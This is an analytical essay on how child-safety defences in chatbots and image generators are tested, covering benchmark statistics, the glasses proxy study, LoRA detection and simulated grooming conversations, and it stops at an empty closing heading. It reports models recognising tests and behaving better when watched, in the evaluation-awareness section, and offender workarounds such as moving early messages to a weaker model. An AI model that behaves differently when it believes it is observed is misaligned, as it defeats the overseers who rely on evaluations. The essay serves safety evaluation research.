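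In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, refused fewer harmless ones, and applied limits for users under 18 more consistently. The improvement in both safety and refusals is encouraging, because a developer could have improved safety alone just by making the model more cautious.

Summary statements like these give outsiders little to check. "Comparable" and "more consistently" compare a model with an earlier one but don't show how often either fails. Developers have good reasons to keep the prompts private, especially if they come from users' conversations. But they could safely publish how many child safety prompts they used, what kinds of request the prompts covered, who graded the responses and how often the graders disagreed. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues published all of this, and they release their prompts only to researchers who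 register. They also keep a larger pool of prompts in reserve to catch developers whose models have learned the public ones.

### What 500 acceptable answers would prove

No model passed every CAREBench prompt, but one may do so soon, and it would be easy to read too much into that. Suppose a model's true failure rate is p. The chance that it gets through 500 independent prompts without failing is (1 − p)^500. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time comes from solving:

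(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.006

At 95% confidence, a model that passes every prompt could therefore still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%, or one response in 167. An early version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model* set "low risk" at 0.1% or less. To support that rating for child safety, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. In a single risk area with 40 prompts, a model that passes them all could still be failing 7% of such requests.

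The 0.6% also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Running the same 500 prompts three times does not test 1,500 different prompts. Offenders' requests are not a random sample from a researcher's list, and offenders try again when a model refuses. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning was about alignment tests, but it applies equally to child safety.

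### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The calculation above assumes perfect grading. Two figures describe how a judge errs. Sensitivity is the share of unacceptable responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out how they distort a result. Written for failures, the equation is:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

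The first part counts the real failures that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which Rogan and Gladen first published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues do not report the sensitivity or specificity of their judges, so any correction needs assumed values. A sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85% would reproduce both their accuracy of about 80% and their kappa of 0.55, provided that people had rejected about 35% of the responses. With those values, GPT-5.4's corrected failure rate is (0.58 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1), or 78%. The same sum for four models gives:

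| Model | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 78% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | −15% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between OpenAI's two models grows from 36 points to 66. The margin of error also grows, from about 4 points to 8 for GPT-5.4, not counting uncertainty about the assumed values.

The impossible figure for Opus 4.6 shows that the assumption is flawed. At a specificity of 85%, the judges would wrongly flag 15% of a flawless model's responses, but they flagged only 7% of Opus's. Their specificity must therefore be higher for Opus than for the average model. The judges passed 99.9% of the answers from the pretend model that always apologised, which suggests that plain refusals are easy to grade. Most mistakes probably occur with long answers that mix caution and help. If so, it would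 be wrong to apply the same correction to every model. Testers need a sample of human verdicts for each model, large enough to estimate both kinds of error.

Failures that the judge misses matter most when a model has a perfect score. If the judge catches only 70% of unacceptable responses, 500 passes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 0.9%, rather than the 0.6% that would apply if it caught them all.

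### Does refusing early mean refusing later?

Using these benchmarks in place of direct tests assumes that a model which refuses the first steps towards abuse will also refuse the prohibited requests that follow. The main argument for this assumption is that later requests are easier to recognise. An uncle might ask about a child's favourite game, but no one has an innocent reason to ask for sexual material about that child. A model that catches the first request should therefore catch the second.

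Research on mental health gives this some support. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company Mpathic tested six models in 300 clinician-designed, role-played conversations about suicide. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Common Sense Media likewise found that chatbots had become better at responding to teenagers who mentioned suicide openly but still missed less obvious conditions. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, doing poorly on the disguised requests in CAREBench and well on the blunter prompts in Safe-Child-LLM. For the same reason, a high failure rate on early requests is weak evidence that a model would produce prohibited material.

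Opus 4.6's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument. The model ranked first of the five at spotting early signs of danger but only third on the blunter prompts, so skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Safe-Child-LLM's prompts come from children and cover many other subjects, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for the later stages of abuse, but it is the closest available comparison on the same models.

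Models can also get worse as a conversation goes on. In simulated conversations, Arif and colleagues saw response quality fall by as much as 0.96 points on a 1-to-5 scale. A good first response is therefore weak evidence that the tenth will be good. An offender also doesn't have to take the steps in order. He can write the early messages himself, or get them from a model with weaker safeguards, and bring only the later request to the model that would have refused him at the start.

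Some real misuse looks nothing like the early requests in these benchmarks. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that users have uploaded abuse images and asked the model to describe them, and have tried to draw it into fictional sexual role-play about children. CAREBench leaves out sexual requests of this kind. OpenAI also relies on separate software to handle such requests, including a tool that compares uploads with known abuse images, so its products may be safer against explicit requests than the model alone.

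The assumption is reasonable for a blunt, standalone written request. It is much weaker for a disguised request or one that comes late in a long conversation, and a text benchmark gives no useful information about what an image generator would draw.

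## Harmless substitutes for illegal images

Testing an image generator directly for CSAM would be a crime in most countries, so researchers test a lawful proxy task instead, assuming that a model's performance on the two tasks is related. In the most thorough example, researchers asked models for pictures of children wearing glasses.

### Why removing illegal images is not enough

Removing every abuse image from the training data might not prevent a model from producing new ones, because image models can combine things they learned from separate pictures. A model trained on some pictures of horses and others of astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on family photographs and adult pornography might produce a sexual picture of a child even if its training data contained none.

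Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used harmless features to show that image models can combine features that appear only separately in their training data. They trained models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of people with glasses who were not blonde. The models could then draw blonde people wearing glasses, but only above a certain amount of training data. The demonstration is clean, but both features are small changes to a face, so it provides little evidence about harder combinations.

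Thorn's 2024 safety principles, written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, address this risk. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, the study that introduced the glasses test, the principles advise developers to remove pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content.

A developer could remove the sexual content instead, but sexual content is harder to define. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that an automatic filter rated as highly sexual, but people still got sexual images from the model. Another team removed every picture of a person, and their model could no longer draw people, which would make a commercial product far less useful.

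### How the glasses study worked

Ana-Maria Creţu and her colleagues released the study in December 2025, and the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted it. They set out to assess, for the first time, whether removing pictures of children from the training data would stop a model from producing CSAM. Their test keeps the child but replaces "sexually explicit conduct" with "wearing glasses". They chose glasses because, like nudity, they change a person's appearance and can affect whether a viewer recognises the person as a child. A picture of a child in glasses also raises no ethical concern.

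The researchers used two public collections of captioned pictures from the web. CC3M has 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face has 34 million pictures with human faces. To find and remove the pictures of children, they compared more than 20 automatic detection methods against human labels. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a sample from CC3M and 87.3% on LAION-Face. Another method found 92.4% on LAION-Face, but running it on the whole collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

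The researchers estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M after filtering, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. Commercial training sets contain billions of pictures, so the same detector would leave millions of pictures of children in them. It also discarded many pictures it should have kept, removing 27% of CC3M although only about 7% of the pictures showed a child.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models on each collection, with and without the filtering. They used the same starting point, settings and order of pictures each time, so that any difference between the models came from the filtering. The models used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, which is popular with offenders, but were built on a much smaller scale than a commercial model.

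The researchers defined success as a game, an idea they borrowed from cryptography. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker sends the model a request.
2. The model produces a picture.
3. A judge decides whether the picture has the features the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

The list of features can be short ("a child wearing glasses") or include an age, a realistic style or the likeness of a particular person. Nobody can try every possible request to prove that an attacker will never win, so the researchers estimated how many rounds an attacker would need.

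The team recruited 1,135 adults online to judge the pictures in the main tests. Each adult saw 12 pictures, and each picture received about five ratings. The raters used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate their confidence that the picture showed a child wearing glasses, and they estimated the age of the youngest person in it. A rating of 1 ("slightly confident") or higher counted as a win for the attacker.

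### Counting the attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

The researchers looked for the smallest n that takes this chance to 95%. For the model trained on filtered CC3M pictures, it was 12. Working backwards gives the success rate of a single attempt:

(1 − r)^12 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

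About 22% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker would typically need four or five tries to succeed once. The filtered LAION-Face model needed only 9 attempts, which implies a success rate of at least 28%. A more systematic attacker needed 9 attempts on CC3M and 7 on LAION-Face.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same average chance of success. A real attacker would notice which requests worked and repeat them, so 12 is probably too high for someone who learns. Even a large fall in the success rate would delay a patient attacker only a little:

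| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Time at 10 seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| About 22% | 12 | 2 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 21 million | About 63 million | 20 years |

Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose a period, such as 20 years, and require the attack to take at least that long. If each attempt took ten seconds, a defence would have to cut the success rate to about one in 21 million, compared with roughly one in five for the filtered models.

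Filtering did have some effect. Raters were about two points less confident on the seven-point scale that a picture from a filtered model showed a child wearing glasses. The people in the successful pictures also looked 6 to 8 years older. In the CC3M tests, their average apparent age rose from 7.6 to 15.0. That may make the model less useful to some offenders, but a 15-year-old is still a child, and a sexual picture of one would still be illegal. The shift also makes the count of 12 less certain, because it is harder to judge whether someone is under 18 when they look close to that age.

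A perfect filter might do better against someone who can only send requests. The team could not remove every child from the training data, so they imitated perfect filtering by testing an existing model with a cartoon character that first appeared after its training ended. They could not get the model to draw the character on request. However, filtering gave no protection once a model's weights were public.

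Besides being a weak defence, filtering made the models worse at some innocent tasks. The filtered LAION-Face model often failed to draw a playground when asked, probably because the filter had removed most playground images along with the children. With both collections, the filtered models drew "mothers" who looked roughly 9 to 13 years older.

### How good a substitute are glasses?

The study measured the defence carefully, but it used pictures of glasses in place of CSAM. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's ability to produce it may differ.

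The glasses test covers only pictures that contain faces, whereas offenders may leave faces out so that nobody can identify the child. Any bodies shown are clothed. Adding glasses to a face is a small change, but a naked body in a particular pose requires a model to get much more right, which suggests that the test overstates the danger. But commercial models learn from far more pictures and are better at combining what they have learned, so the test could also understate it.

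Glasses may also be too easy because many children wear them, and some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing them. The filtered models may therefore have copied complete examples instead of combining two separate ideas. Kale and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by excluding every blonde person with glasses, but they did not test pictures of children. A stronger proxy would pair childhood with a feature that never occurs with it in the training data.

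It is also unclear what an offender would accept as a success. Someone who wants a realistic picture of a young child would reject many of the pictures that counted as successes in the study and would need more than 12 attempts, while someone content with a crude drawing of a teenager might need fewer. The researchers argue that a defence should aim to make a model useless to offenders, and they call for studies of the generated images that offenders collect. Without that evidence, nobody can say what score a defence needs to reach.

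The most basic doubt is whether performance on the two tasks is related at all. Creţu and colleagues could not check this, because producing CSAM is illegal in the countries where they work.

These doubts weaken good results more than bad ones. When a defence fails a harmless test within 12 attempts, a developer has good reason to distrust it. Part of that conclusion doesn't depend on the glasses, because the filter was supposed to leave the model unable to draw children at all and the model still drew them.

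A good result would be much less informative. The real material might be easier to produce than the substitute, and offenders might find requests that the researchers never tried. Offenders can also share computing costs and wait days for a result. The size of the test also limits what a good result can show. The largest test of a single filtered model used 900 pictures. If none of them had shown a child in glasses, the true success rate could still have been as high as one in 300. At that rate, an attacker would need about 900 attempts, or two and a half hours at ten seconds each. In general, a perfect result rules out only attackers who would give up after about as many attempts as the test made.

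Besides glasses, researchers use adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children as substitutes, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. They say the results might not carry over to real material, because a model may represent that material differently and offenders may alter models in ways that the substitutes don't imitate. They want authorised organisations to repeat the tests on real material under the UK's technology testing defence, which was not yet operational in November 2026.

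According to Kale and colleagues, some developers use proxies and others avoid testing in this area entirely. Using a proxy seems better, provided the developer doesn't treat a pass as proof of safety, because even a poor proxy can expose a weak defence.

Testers of biological weapons risk face a similar problem and also use harmless stand-ins. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well language models use protein design tools, and finds that they can make protein design easier for people with less expertise. Protein design is relevant to weapons, but it is not the same as making one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on protein design risks that used "safe biological proxies". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking such a proxy by scoring how similar the harmless and dangerous tasks are, then using data from many pairs of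 tasks to learn how well similarity predicts a valid proxy. In its worked example, a harmless protein task has a similarity of 0.78 to a dangerous one and an 88% chance of being a valid proxy. The 88% rests on assumed values rather than data, so the example illustrates the method without testing the link to the real hazard. The same values would give two tasks with no similarity a 68% chance.

### Inspecting a model without producing an image

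Some researchers examine the model itself, so they don't need a picture. Their methods apply mainly to LoRAs, small add-on files that specialise an image model in a subject or style. LoRAs have many innocent uses, but offenders also use them to specialise models in CSAM. A website that hosts LoRAs would like to find the harmful ones before anyone downloads them, but it can't lawfully test them by generating images with them.

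The descriptions that come with the files are unreliable. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected data on 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting site. Only about a fifth of the files contained a detailed record of their training, and uploaders can falsify descriptions.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) developed a method called Gaussian probing. They attach a LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise with no written request, and record the activity in the model's internal layers. They stop before the model turns that activity into a picture. A simple classifier then learns which activity patterns distinguish harmful LoRAs from harmless ones.

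This team was able to test its method on 126 LoRAs made for producing CSAM. Authorised organisations kept control of the files throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or handled any abuse images. For comparison, the team used around 1,000 LoRAs from the hosting site CivitAI, some for ordinary subjects and some for adult pornography. The classifier identified all 126 CSAM files. It also flagged up to about 4% of the others, depending on the base model and the type of LoRA. Some of the flagged pornography files may have been correct detections, if their makers had included abuse images in the training data.

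A perfect detection rate is less conclusive when the samples are this small:

| Base model | CSAM files tested | Files missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The last column assumes the files are independent. The uncertainty is greater if several came from the same maker, but the researchers withhold the files' sources for security reasons. They describe the result as evidence that the file types can be told apart under the conditions they tested, and do not claim near-perfect detection in everyday use.

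False alarms would also burden a large website. If a site received 100,000 harmless LoRAs in a month and the classifier flagged 1% of them, staff would have 1,000 files to investigate and could not check them by generating pictures. The method is better suited to choosing files for closer review than to deleting them automatically.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also simulated an uploader who tries to disguise a file, using LoRAs for ordinary subjects and for adult pornography. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful file above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing scored 0.92 before the disguise and 0.94 after it. A simpler classifier that read the files' raw numbers fell from 0.92 to 0.83, because it had partly relied on incidental differences in how people trained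 the two kinds of file. The test covered only one disguise, and others may work better.

Africa and colleagues tried an approach that doesn't run the model. A LoRA consists of changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers calculated the direction of the strongest change in each layer they examined and trained a classifier on these directions. This needs much less computing power than Gaussian probing, which makes it attractive for a site with many uploads.

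The researchers used apparent age as the substitute for CSAM. They trained harmless LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and the classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. For LoRAs trained on mixtures of child and adult faces, the classifier's confidence that a LoRA was about children rose with the share of child faces. The classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs about unrelated subjects such as birds and textures, so it would probably not overwhelm a site with false alarms about such files.

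However, a classifier that detects childhood rather than abuse might flag a LoRA that a parent trained on family photographs or that an illustrator made for a children's book. A useful detector would also need to detect sexual content, and to work on files that contain both. Africa and colleagues tested only harmless substitutes and say that their results do not guarantee success on real CSAM files. The organisations that hold the 126 files could run this classifier on them to find out whether age is a good enough substitute.

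Neither method replaces the glasses test, because both look for files that somebody has specialised. A general-purpose model might be able to combine children and sexual content without any add-on. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can detect that ability by examining the inside of an ordinary model, for which reliably labelled examples are even harder to obtain.

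## Simulated conversations that stop early

Conversations are in one way easier to test than images, because a tester can keep the real subject and leave out only the prohibited part. This kind of partial simulation can run for dozens of messages, whereas Krishna-Kumar and colleagues graded a single reply to each CAREBench prompt.

### How a partial simulation works

A language model called a user simulator plays the human. Researchers give it a persona, a goal and a writing style. It might play a lonely 13-year-old, or an adult who spreads a request for help over many friendly messages. The simulator and the model under test exchange messages until a stopping rule ends the conversation. A grader, usually a judge model, then marks the unacceptable replies in the transcript.

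Testers set the stopping rule in advance so that nobody has to decide during a disturbing conversation whether to let it go on. Each simulated message should be checked against the rule before the tested model sees it, because the model's reply could contain prohibited content.

The records should also show why each conversation stopped. If the tested model made the conversation sexual, the tester should count a failure. If the simulator did, the conversation counts as safe only up to that point. A tester who discarded every stopped conversation would leave some of the worst failures out of the results.

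### Where to make the cut

A tester can end a simulated conversation at a set stage, for example just before the simulated user raises sex. The conversation unfolds naturally until then, and the tested model cannot tell that it will be cut short. But the result covers only the early stages.

Testers can replace the prohibited part of the conversation with a neutral summary and then resume the test. For example, they might write one sentence saying that an adult has abused the child, then have the simulated child ask the chatbot for help. This suits tests of how a model supports a child who discloses abuse, but the summary plainly gives the model information that a real child might hint at or hide, so the model has less to work out.

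The tester can also write the earlier conversation in advance, present it to the model as its own, and grade only the next reply. Every model then faces the same situation, and a single reply takes little work to produce and check. However, the tested model might never have given the replies in that history. A model that would have redirected the child at the second message still has to answer the fortieth, and a careless model benefits from warnings it didn't write.

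*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on conversations in which all of the chatbot's earlier replies are its own. The researchers ran a live conversation until the chatbot offered help, set a limit or asked about something the simulated teenager had not revealed. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. The method cannot test a moment that a chatbot never reaches. For example, if a chatbot sets no limits, researchers cannot see whether it would keep them.

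### What StagePilot can contribute

An and colleagues built StagePilot to simulate grooming for prevention training, in which teenagers would practise recognising an offender's tactics under adult supervision. To avoid exposing anyone during development, they had one program play the offender and another play the teenager.

In StagePilot, a planner reads the last four messages and chooses one of O'Connell's six grooming stages for the offender's next message, either the current stage or the one before or after it. A language model then writes that message, and another model replies as the teenager. An and colleagues trained the planner on decoy transcripts and rewarded it for approaching the final stage and for keeping the teenager's replies positive.

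An and colleagues ran 100 conversations with each of several methods. A language model that was only instructed to work through the stages reached the last one in 14 conversations. A planner that imitated the transcripts reached it in 52, and the best planner in 95. They describe the gain from 52 to 95 as a 43% relative improvement, but 43 appears to be the difference in percentage points. The relative improvement is 83%.

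Six adults judged about 82% of 30 sampled excerpts to be human-like. Four specialists in online safety and grooming recognised patterns such as rapport building and attempts at secrecy, but found that the simulated conversations moved faster and adapted less than real ones.

Evaluators could borrow the idea of choosing a stage before writing each message. A stopping rule could then check the planned stage instead of having to recognise a dangerous one from finished text. Because the stage of every message would be known, a platform could also use the simulated conversations to measure how early its grooming detector raises the alarm.

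The StagePilot conversations themselves are less useful. They averaged 73 exchanges, about 32 of them in the last two stages, where the offender introduces sexual topics and tries to arrange a meeting. A lawful test might have to cut all of these. The offender spent only about four exchanges checking for supervision and creating a sense of exclusivity. Those stages matter most for a partial simulation because a detector would ideally recognise grooming then, before anything sexual happens, but StagePilot has the least material on them.

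StagePilot's results also cannot serve as a safety score, because no chatbot is being tested. Reaching the last stage measures how well the planner steers a simulation. A real child might block the sender, but the simulated teenager can never leave, because a conversation ends only after the final stage or at a limit of 151 exchanges. The training transcripts come from the mid-2000s, and An and colleagues have not yet tested whether the simulations teach teenagers anything.

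### Testing chatbots with simulated children

In *LLM Safety for Children*, Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) created 560 simulated children with varied personalities and interests. Each had a goal related to one of 14 kinds of harm and held a conversation with each of six models. Conversations lasted up to five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. The researchers then used a judge model to determine whether any reply was harmful.

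Even the Llama 2 models, which did best, had a failure rate of 29.6%, and refusals made up more than 60% of their safe conversations. Across all six models, conversations about sexual content failed 75.4% of the time with simulated children and 16.7% with simulated adults. For child exploitation, the figures were 22.5% and 9.2%.

Those models are now several generations old. Rath and colleagues also chose a lightly restricted model to play the child and had it converse adversarially, so their figures apply to children who push a chatbot towards harmful responses. They did not check whether the simulated children behaved like real ones.

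SAFE-Teen is newer and much larger. Twelve clinicians helped design it, including its 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Mock and colleagues produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. They graded the conversations against 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot encouraged emotional dependence or kept romantic and sexual boundaries.

| Measure | No added instructions | Instructions about a teenage user |
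|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first. They greatly reduced behaviour that they explicitly discouraged, but did not help chatbots notice a danger that the teenager only hinted at. The failure rates are higher than those for an average conversation because a chatbot was marked as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario.

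Failure rates in the copied conversations depended on how the teenager responded. Without the added instructions, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when the teenager accepted it. With the instructions, the difference was 1.6 points. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on substance misuse rose by 11.9 points without the instructions and 4.0 points with them. SAFE-Teen mainly concerns mental health, but a test of early grooming could use the same design.

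In five-turn conversations where Arif and colleagues simulated a younger child, replies got worse mainly because models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase. Telling the model the child's age did not significantly slow the decline. A grader that checks only for harmful content would miss most of this decline.

Simulators can also talk to finished products. In KORA Benchmark's *we evaluated the ai apps kids use*, a model acting as a child held conversations with live apps, and a judge model graded them. The benchmark covered 11 products and 26 risks. The report says Character.AI promised a simulated lonely 10-year-old a secret and lasting bond. Like a test-account audit, this approach includes an app's own filters in the test, but it is easier to repeat.

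### Do simulators behave like people?

Evidence from adults suggests that simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to carry out customer service tasks normally given to simulators, then scored 31 simulators on how closely they resembled the people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave all their information at the start and seldom complained about mistakes.

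Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, which compared seven simulators with 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. This matters for child safety because some failures in *SAFE-Teen* became more common when the teenager declined help or challenged a limit.

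A simulator may also disagree for different reasons than a person would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at what people wrote after a chatbot either challenged or endorsed their opinion. Among those who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, mostly when it judged the chatbot to be wrong. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to challenges more like people did, but pushed back too often overall. Mock and colleagues partly avoided this problem by assigning the teenager's reaction. Their results show how a chatbot responds when a teenager pushes back, but not how often teenagers do so.

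Language models imitate children less well than adults because their answers show knowledge that children lack. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian children aged 8 to 11 who had taken reading tests. The children in the comparison group answered 68.7% of questions correctly. Models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who might make mistakes, scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. In each pair of models the researchers compared, the more capable one was less realistic. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did. A simulated child with this flaw would understand every warning a chatbot gave, even a badly explained one.

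*Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) found that model-written descriptions of picture stories differed from children's in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. Adult reviewers may not notice such differences. Clinicians rated SAFE-Teen's chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked it. Human reviewers judged 70% of a sample of Arif and colleagues' simulated questions to be clearly childlike.

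Some evidence favours simulators. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concluded that they can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing AI assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) points out that this finding comes from maths tutoring and document writing, where simulators ranked assistants in much the same order as people did. Simulated children might likewise show which of two chatbots is safer even if they misestimate both failure rates, but researchers would first have to compare the rankings with evidence from real children.

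Tests could borrow a better design from the training of people who interview children about suspected abuse. *Extended reality (XR) in psychosocial and forensic interventions* describes child avatars whose answers follow probabilities drawn from data on how real children disclose abuse. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, such avatars often said they did not know or changed the subject, and the language models interviewing them mostly failed to follow up. A chatbot test could use similar data to decide whether the simulated child discloses, deflects or leaves, and use a language model only to write the child's messages.

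### What stopping early costs

Suppose that a tester runs 200 conversations of 10 turns and sees no failures. That makes 2,000 turns, so the risk per turn could still be as high as 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%, at 95% confidence. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one failure over 50 turns would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^50 ≈ 0.07

About 7% of long conversations could therefore contain a failure even though the test found none. Fifty turns is a realistic length, since the chats with real victims that Ringenberg and colleagues studied averaged 523 lines. Lowering the figure to 1% would take about 15,000 turns without a failure. If the risk per turn is constant, 1,500 short conversations would be as informative as 300 long ones.

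But the risk is unlikely to be constant. Rath and colleagues reported the turn at which harmful conversations first went wrong. Averaged over their 14 categories, about 42% of conversations failed, which makes it possible to estimate the risk at each turn:

| Turn | Share of failures that began here | Risk among conversations still safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 48% | 23% |
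| 4 | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |

A test that stopped after two turns would have found only 28% of the failing conversations. Extrapolating from those two turns with a constant risk per turn would still have predicted failures in only about 27% of five-turn conversations, compared with the actual 42%.

Grooming gives reason to expect the risk to rise as a conversation goes on, because an offender builds trust so that a later request will meet less resistance. A chatbot may also become easier to manipulate over a long conversation, because each friendly exchange makes the next request seem less suspicious. The risk could also rise as a child's attachment to a chatbot deepens over several weeks.

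The risk could also fall. Mock and colleagues found that the reasoning some chatbots recorded before replying identified a warning sign as a safety concern in 69% of opening turns and in 89% of cases after a full disclosure. The conversations most prone to failure also tend to fail early, so the ones that continue are more robust.

The next table assumes a risk of 0.15% per turn for the first 10 turns and shows how much depends on what happens afterwards:

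| Risk per turn from turn 11 | Chance of a failure within 50 turns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 0.15% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 19% |
| 1% | 34% |

Running more 10-turn conversations cannot show which row is right. A tester with a limited budget should therefore let some conversations run much longer on subjects that can remain lawful, such as emotional dependence. If replies get worse in these longer conversations, the tester has less reason to trust a short test of grooming.

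### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures this evaluation awareness by checking whether a model mentions a test unprompted and whether it can distinguish tests from real use when asked.

Current models often notice that they are being tested. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's rate of evaluation awareness as significant and said that the model did not always put it into words. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured unspoken awareness too. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that work, gives a rate of about 29% of audit scenarios, based on the model's internal activity. Counting only what a model says would therefore underestimate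 how often it notices. These were general alignment tests, and the rate in conversations with simulated children could be quite different.

Noticing a test does not always change what a model does. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signals of test awareness, the model cooperated more with human misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little, according to the same summary. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which altering awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. It also cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. The misuse result is the most worrying here, because a simulated offender tests whether a model will cooperate with misuse.

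Some evaluators have decided they could not rely on their results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The tests were variants of only three core scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation.

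If a model recognises 29% of the simulated conversations as simulated and always behaves well in those, a 7% failure rate across all the conversations means that it fails about 10% of the ones it takes for real. If the same model fails none of 200 conversations, only 142 of them provide evidence about ordinary use, and the highest failure rate consistent with the result rises from 1.5% to 2.1%. If it recognised 90% of them, only 20 would provide that evidence, and the highest consistent failure rate would be about 14%.

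The steps testers take to keep the scene lawful may reveal to the model that it is being tested. A simulated offender who repeatedly approaches a sexual subject and turns back would seem odd, as would a child who describes abuse in the neutral language of a case file. Reusing one scenario with small changes is another clue. Stopping early doesn't by itself reveal the test, because the conversation ends after the model's last reply.

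Long tests may make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), chatbot characters often remarked that they were being evaluated, and did so more as a session went on. Each character answered a series of test scenarios in one conversation, and the researchers ran each item only once, so the result is a reason for caution but does not establish a trend. Testers can reduce the problem by using natural scenarios and starting a new conversation for each one. They should also report results separately for conversations in which the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

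### Who should have access to the simulators?

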